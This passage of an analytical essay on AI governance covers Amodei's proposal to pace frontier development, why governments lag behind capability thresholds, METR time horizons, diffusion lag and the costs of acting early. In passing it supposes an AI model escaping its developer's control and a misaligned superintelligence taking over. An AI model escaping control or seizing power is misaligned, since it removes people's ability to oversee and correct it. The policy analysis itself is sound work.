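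In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, spreading those standards does not justify staying in the lead, because leading also speeds up the race. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field and that a company in second place can still set an example, though a weaker one.

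### Objections from competition

Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a slower race, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do. The AI Daily Brief notes the criticism that the industry is asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. This criticism is fair when applied to the industry as a whole but less fair when applied to a single company, which can stop only its own work. A law binding all American companies would remove the dilemma among them.

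Critics also distrust the people making the proposal. Karpf (2026) agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial racing makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their objection is stronger against private agreements between rivals, which could also protect profits, than against limits set by a legislature and enforced by a regulator.

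The prospects for such a law are uncertain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Parekh recalls that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft quickly backed the September plan, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation but that the new Democratic Congress could pass a bill.

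A US law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei thinks are rarely more than six to 12 months behind American ones. He would combine slower development with tighter export controls on chips. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models they draw on would be less capable. Both replies support a limited delay better than an open-ended one, since American companies could lose a lead of several months if they waited too long. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is fairly pessimistic about both domestic and international limits, though more hopeful about domestic ones.

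### Objections from verification

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR's work at Anthropic supports his argument, since the company could redact the findings.

The November proposal would partly solve this problem by giving government or licensed testers the power to block training and release. Until Congress passes such a law, evaluators can report broken promises but not prevent them. Compliance with an international agreement would be even harder to check, because each government would have to accept inspectors or find another way to tell what its rival was training.

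### Objections from delayed benefits

Amodei stresses the harm of delay as strongly as his critics do. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI brings cures on that scale, a year's delay could mean many more deaths.

He replies that progress would still feel fast, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to make models safer. Doctors and scientists could keep using existing models in the meantime. A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it postpones, but both amounts are guesses. A delay tied to particular safety work, such as Anthropic's plan to secure its next model before training it, is easier to justify than one with no stated purpose.

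## Why institutions fall behind

AI companies usually had some response around the time a model crossed a threshold. Governments were slower, and for several thresholds they had nothing planned. The table compares the cases by their four dates, with separate columns for company and government responses. It leaves out international red lines because they are a proposed response rather than an ability.

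| Threshold | First clear warning | Agreed definition | Crossing | Company response in force | Public response in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with known biological weapons | July 2023 | May 2025, within the industry | Between May 2025 and September 2026 | May 2025, with an 11-month gap | EU duties August 2025, enforceable August 2026; no US rule |
| Cyberattack (High) | December 2023 | February 2026, within the industry | February to April 2026 | February 2026 | Same EU duties; no US rule |
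| Much faster AI research | October 2024 | None shared; Anthropic last revised its own in July 2026 | Probably July to November 2026 | Partial, November 2026 | None specific |
| Full automation of AI research | By October 2024 | None | Not by December 2026 | Plans only | None specific |
| EU compute limit | None; lawmakers chose the number afterwards | December 2023 | March 2023 | Does not apply | August 2025, enforceable August 2026 |
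| Whole office jobs | May 2025 | None | Not by December 2026 | None | No new measures |

Models have probably crossed the first three thresholds, and the warnings came 21 to 38 months earlier. A government could have done a good deal in that time, so lack of warning does not explain the last column.

### Measurements arrive after the models

Evaluators can test a model only once it exists, and they may not get to it for some time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity can delay results or make it skip a release. On 5 November, METR published its review of the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier.

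Harder tests add to the delay. METR's November update included longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the evaluations useful. A computer can mark many coding tasks, but a task like this needs expert judges.

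Companies can also be late to notice problems with their own safeguards, as Anthropic was with an 11-month gap in its biological filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes how the company raised its assessment of the biological risk after finding the gap. Anyone checking in late 2025 would have thought the filters were fully in place.

One remedy is to measure AI research directly instead of waiting for the models it produces. In May, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of AI progress. For much the same reason, Anthropic eventually relied on a forecast to declare that its AI research threshold had been met.

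Slow measurement explains the AI research row well but the others less well. OpenAI already had its cyber results when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Europe's compute rule was late even though it did not depend on testing models.

### Companies hold the best evidence

Developers know how their models performed on internal tests and what went wrong during training, and they can use models that nobody outside the company has seen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these "information asymmetries" among the main obstacles for policymakers. Outsiders cannot get this information by repeating the work, because the largest training runs are too expensive. Their cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and would pass $1 billion by 2027 at that rate.

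A company can publish accurate information that leaves out important facts. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said about six weeks before METR's report that its research speed-up was at least 1.5. It had given an upper limit of 2 in August, so the two statements suggested a figure somewhere in between, but its private estimate was already close to 2.

Full disclosure would not have settled the matter either, because, according to METR, much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers know where the gaps are. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material.

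If governments are slow partly because companies hold the evidence privately, we would expect companies to respond first, and they did in the biology and cyber rows. But governments are no better prepared for the automation of office work, even though payroll records and tests on freelance projects are public. EU negotiators also knew about GPT-4 when they agreed on the compute limit.

### Acting before the evidence is clear

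A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". It is especially difficult for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

The problem is older than AI, and David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) as the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they can see the harms, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the motor car's worst problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

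Collingridge, who did not think better forecasting would solve this, advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could correct cheaply if wrong. For example, suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and would prevent $20 billion of harm over ten years if the danger is real. If nobody can repeal the rule for ten years, it costs $10 billion whether or not the danger is real, so it is worth adopting only if the chance that the danger is real is above 50%.

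Now suppose the rule lapses after one year unless new evidence confirms the danger. A false alarm then costs $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and the rule is worth adopting if

20p > 10p + (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 9%. The example assumes that a year is long enough to find out. Anthropic took about 16 months to go from "not yet determined" to "crossed" on biological weapons, so a real rule might need to last longer before it lapsed.

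Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rules out waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. It proposes addressing some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the relevant capabilities. Deferral is safe only if someone sees the danger early enough to build a defence, which DeepMind expects if safety research speeds up alongside capabilities.

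As the biology row shows, Anthropic and OpenAI handled the dilemma by applying safeguards before they were sure of the danger. Anthropic later loosened its safeguards because they blocked too much legitimate work. A company can make such a correction in a day, but a legislature that writes a detailed rule into a statute usually has to pass another statute to change it.

### Law runs on a fixed calendar

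Legislative sessions, consultation periods and the dates on which legal duties begin don't move when AI progress speeds up. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his co-editors called the resulting gap the "pacing problem" in a 2011 book, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant argued that laws tend to be written as if a technology will stay the same, and that the bodies able to update them had become slower.

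Technical standards have also fallen behind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Two of the main international standards date from 2023, the year GPT-4 came out.

If an ability doubles every d months, then over the T months that a law takes, it grows by a factor of

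2^(T/d)

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it doubles six times, or grows by a factor of 64, in the two years that a law might take to pass.

| Time from decision to enforcement | Growth if the horizon doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|
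| 12 months | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 32 months (the EU, from agreeing its compute limit to enforcing it) | 256-fold | 24-fold |

Over the longer run, time horizons doubled roughly every seven months. The recent rate seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a 10% change in a four-month doubling time would put growth over two years anywhere from 44-fold to 102-fold. The horizons themselves were less reliable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people's task times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

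### Why 64 times the horizon is not 64 times the danger

The difficulty of multiplying the time horizon by a given amount depends on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A 64-fold rise from half a minute includes the range from two to 30 minutes, where difficulty increases little, while a 64-fold rise from an hour starts above that range.

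If a model already completes a harmful task half the time, further improvement can at most double its success rate. The same improvement might take a much longer task from almost impossible to routine. Danger therefore tends to rise in jumps as particular tasks come within reach. It also depends on how many people want to attack and what defences they meet.

Progress on tidy tasks may also overstate progress on real work. Naam found that the horizon OpenAI observed internally grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

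The factor of 64 shows that lawmakers should not base a statute on what today's models can do. It is weaker evidence about whether the law will be late, which depends on when they start. If a government had started work on a law on the day of each warning in the table, and each law had taken two years, the cyberattack law would have been ready two months before the earliest crossing date. The laws on biological weapons and AI research would have arrived during the period when models were probably crossing those thresholds.

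A law that took 32 months, as Europe's did, would have come four to six months too late for the cyberattack threshold and at least seven months too late for the AI research threshold. Slow lawmaking explains part of the delay, but much of it came before anyone in government had started work.

### The cost of going first

A company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to one that does not. It also bears only part of the harm from an accident, because many of the victims would never have used its product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats both as market failures, and adds that countries face a similar choice when they see AI as a source of economic and military strength.

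Competition should therefore cause longer delays when a response would do more harm to a company's business, and the table fits this fairly well. Filters for a narrow range of biological topics affect few customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI introduced theirs within about two months of each other. Slowing AI research could make a company lose its lead, and in that area Anthropic has adopted a much shorter waiting period than Amodei recommends for the industry.

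The office work row needs a different explanation. Few governments have modernised their unemployment insurance with AI in mind, even though doing so would not put them at a disadvantage to rivals.

### Thresholds that give governments nothing to do

Company frameworks set out what the developer will do when a model reaches a threshold. They do not direct a health ministry to order protective equipment or a labour department to extend benefits, and a company has no authority to do so. Anthropic's declaration in November changed the company's own plans but did not prompt any public body to act.

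*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that policy has focused too much on modifying what AI can do and too little on adaptation, meaning changes in the rest of society that reduce the harm from a given level of AI capability. Much of this work would fall to groups that have not signed a safety framework, such as hospitals, banks, software maintainers and sellers of synthetic DNA.

This explanation fits more of the table than any other. The EU compute limit is the only threshold that assigned work to a public body, and the only one with its own public response in force, though that response came late. Agencies with a standing duty have moved quickly even without a threshold, as Britain's cyber agency did on the autumn's AI-assisted attacks and the US National Security Agency reportedly did on encryption.

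Assigning a task does not guarantee that anyone completes it, as the missed deadline for replacing the US DNA-screening framework shows.

### The time before an ability spreads

A government that is late to respond may still have some time, because an ability that first appears in one company's best model takes a while to become widely available. This delay is called the diffusion lag. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time this lag gives defenders an "adaptation buffer". By her definition, the buffer starts when people can clearly forecast the ability and ends when bad actors can get it.

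Toner's argument starts from the falling cost of reproducing a given AI ability, the same trend that makes compute limits go out of date. She says that something that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. Keeping such an ability from terrorists indefinitely would require watching more and more people with less and less effect. She would instead use the time before the ability spreads to strengthen defences, for example by preparing critical infrastructure operators for AI-driven attacks and expanding disease monitoring.

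Institutions have probably had less and less time to prepare before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025, it put the average lag at around three months on its index of general capability. The lag on a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter, so three months to a year is a reasonable range for planning.

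OpenAI's public forecast for cyberattack capability came three months before its first High rating in that category. Adding a diffusion lag of three to 12 months gives a buffer of six to 15 months.

| Response | Time needed | Fits a buffer of 6 to 15 months? |
|---|---|---|
| A well-staffed company patches its own software | Weeks | Yes |
| DNA sellers meet the 2024 US screening framework | 12 months allowed | Only towards the long end |
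| A new law takes effect on the EU's timetable | 32 months | No |
| Everyone moves to a new encryption standard | Up to 20 years or more | No |

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer with better forecasts, so that defenders start earlier, and with limited restrictions that delay wide release. Anthropic tried such restrictions with Claude Mythos Preview, but they may have given defenders no more than about two extra months.

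Some attackers don't have to wait for the buffer to end, because they can buy illegally resold access to commercial models. Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking, and that several threats arriving at once could overwhelm any defence.

She also limits her argument to misuse. If a company's own model speeds up research dangerously or escapes control, the harm can begin inside that company before the ability spreads to others, so nobody gets a buffer.

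### What cannot wait for better AI

One argument for leaving these problems to future AI assumes that AI will soon become far more capable. In one version, a misaligned superintelligence would take over no matter what else people had prepared, while an aligned one could handle the remaining problems better than people can, so only alignment would be worth working on now.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that some tasks can wait until AI can help. For example, searching by hand for new drugs has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. But they argue that other work cannot wait.

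Some dangers arise before AI is capable enough to manage them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control the more powerful systems that came later.

Even with the best advice, countries need years to negotiate treaties and build institutions, and officials need time to learn a subject. Leaders chosen now may still be in office when the most capable systems arrive. Early rules can also last. The main treaty on outer space has been effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments are now shaping the norms for autonomous weapons.

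Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever country does so will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country may well prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

The opportunity disappears as one side becomes confident. Suppose the winner would keep 80% and give the loser 20%, and each country values a share by its square root, so that the first part matters most. A country whose chance of winning is q gains from the deal if

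q√0.8 + (1 − q)√0.2 > q

which holds until q reaches about 81%. Beyond that point, the likely winner would rather take the gamble. The calculation assumes that each side trusts the other to keep its promise, which may be the harder problem.

Institutions that start work early can get useful help from AI sooner. Civil servants in sensitive posts in the US and UK cannot easily use the best publicly available models, and changing the procurement and security rules takes time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also proposes agreeing in advance on a trigger to mark the start of the most rapid change, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed trigger, each step may seem too small to justify a response.

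The argument is most persuasive for tasks that depend on human consent or physical construction. AI could help maintainers write software patches, but a better model will not shorten an election cycle or make a rival government trust an inspector. The argument is weaker as a guide to priorities, because the list of problems also includes space settlement and the rights of digital minds, and a government with few experts cannot prepare for all of them.

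### The case against hurrying

Strong measures can be very burdensome even when the danger is real. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The limits were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb depends on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI models are much easier to copy, so a similar effort to limit their spread could be just as burdensome and achieve less.

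Warnings are also sometimes wrong. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The mistake, if it was one, did little damage because OpenAI could easily reverse it. False alarms may still make the public less willing to believe the next warning.

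Both objections are stronger against permanent or sweeping rules than against starting early, and at least one institution has acted early without getting stuck with a mistake. In July 1974, a group of leading biologists publicly asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared that the work could create dangerous microbes. Researchers largely complied, and a conference at Asilomar in California drew up safety rules in February 1975. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health began requiring the researchers it funded to follow detailed guidelines.

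The feared microbes did not appear, and the institutes began relaxing the guidelines within three years. Some research had been slower and more expensive than it needed to be, but the field recovered quickly and later produced synthetic insulin.

The agency could move this fast because it already paid for much of the research and could revise its own guidelines without a new law. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they raise their own money, so a government would need another way to constrain them, such as a licence or a contract.
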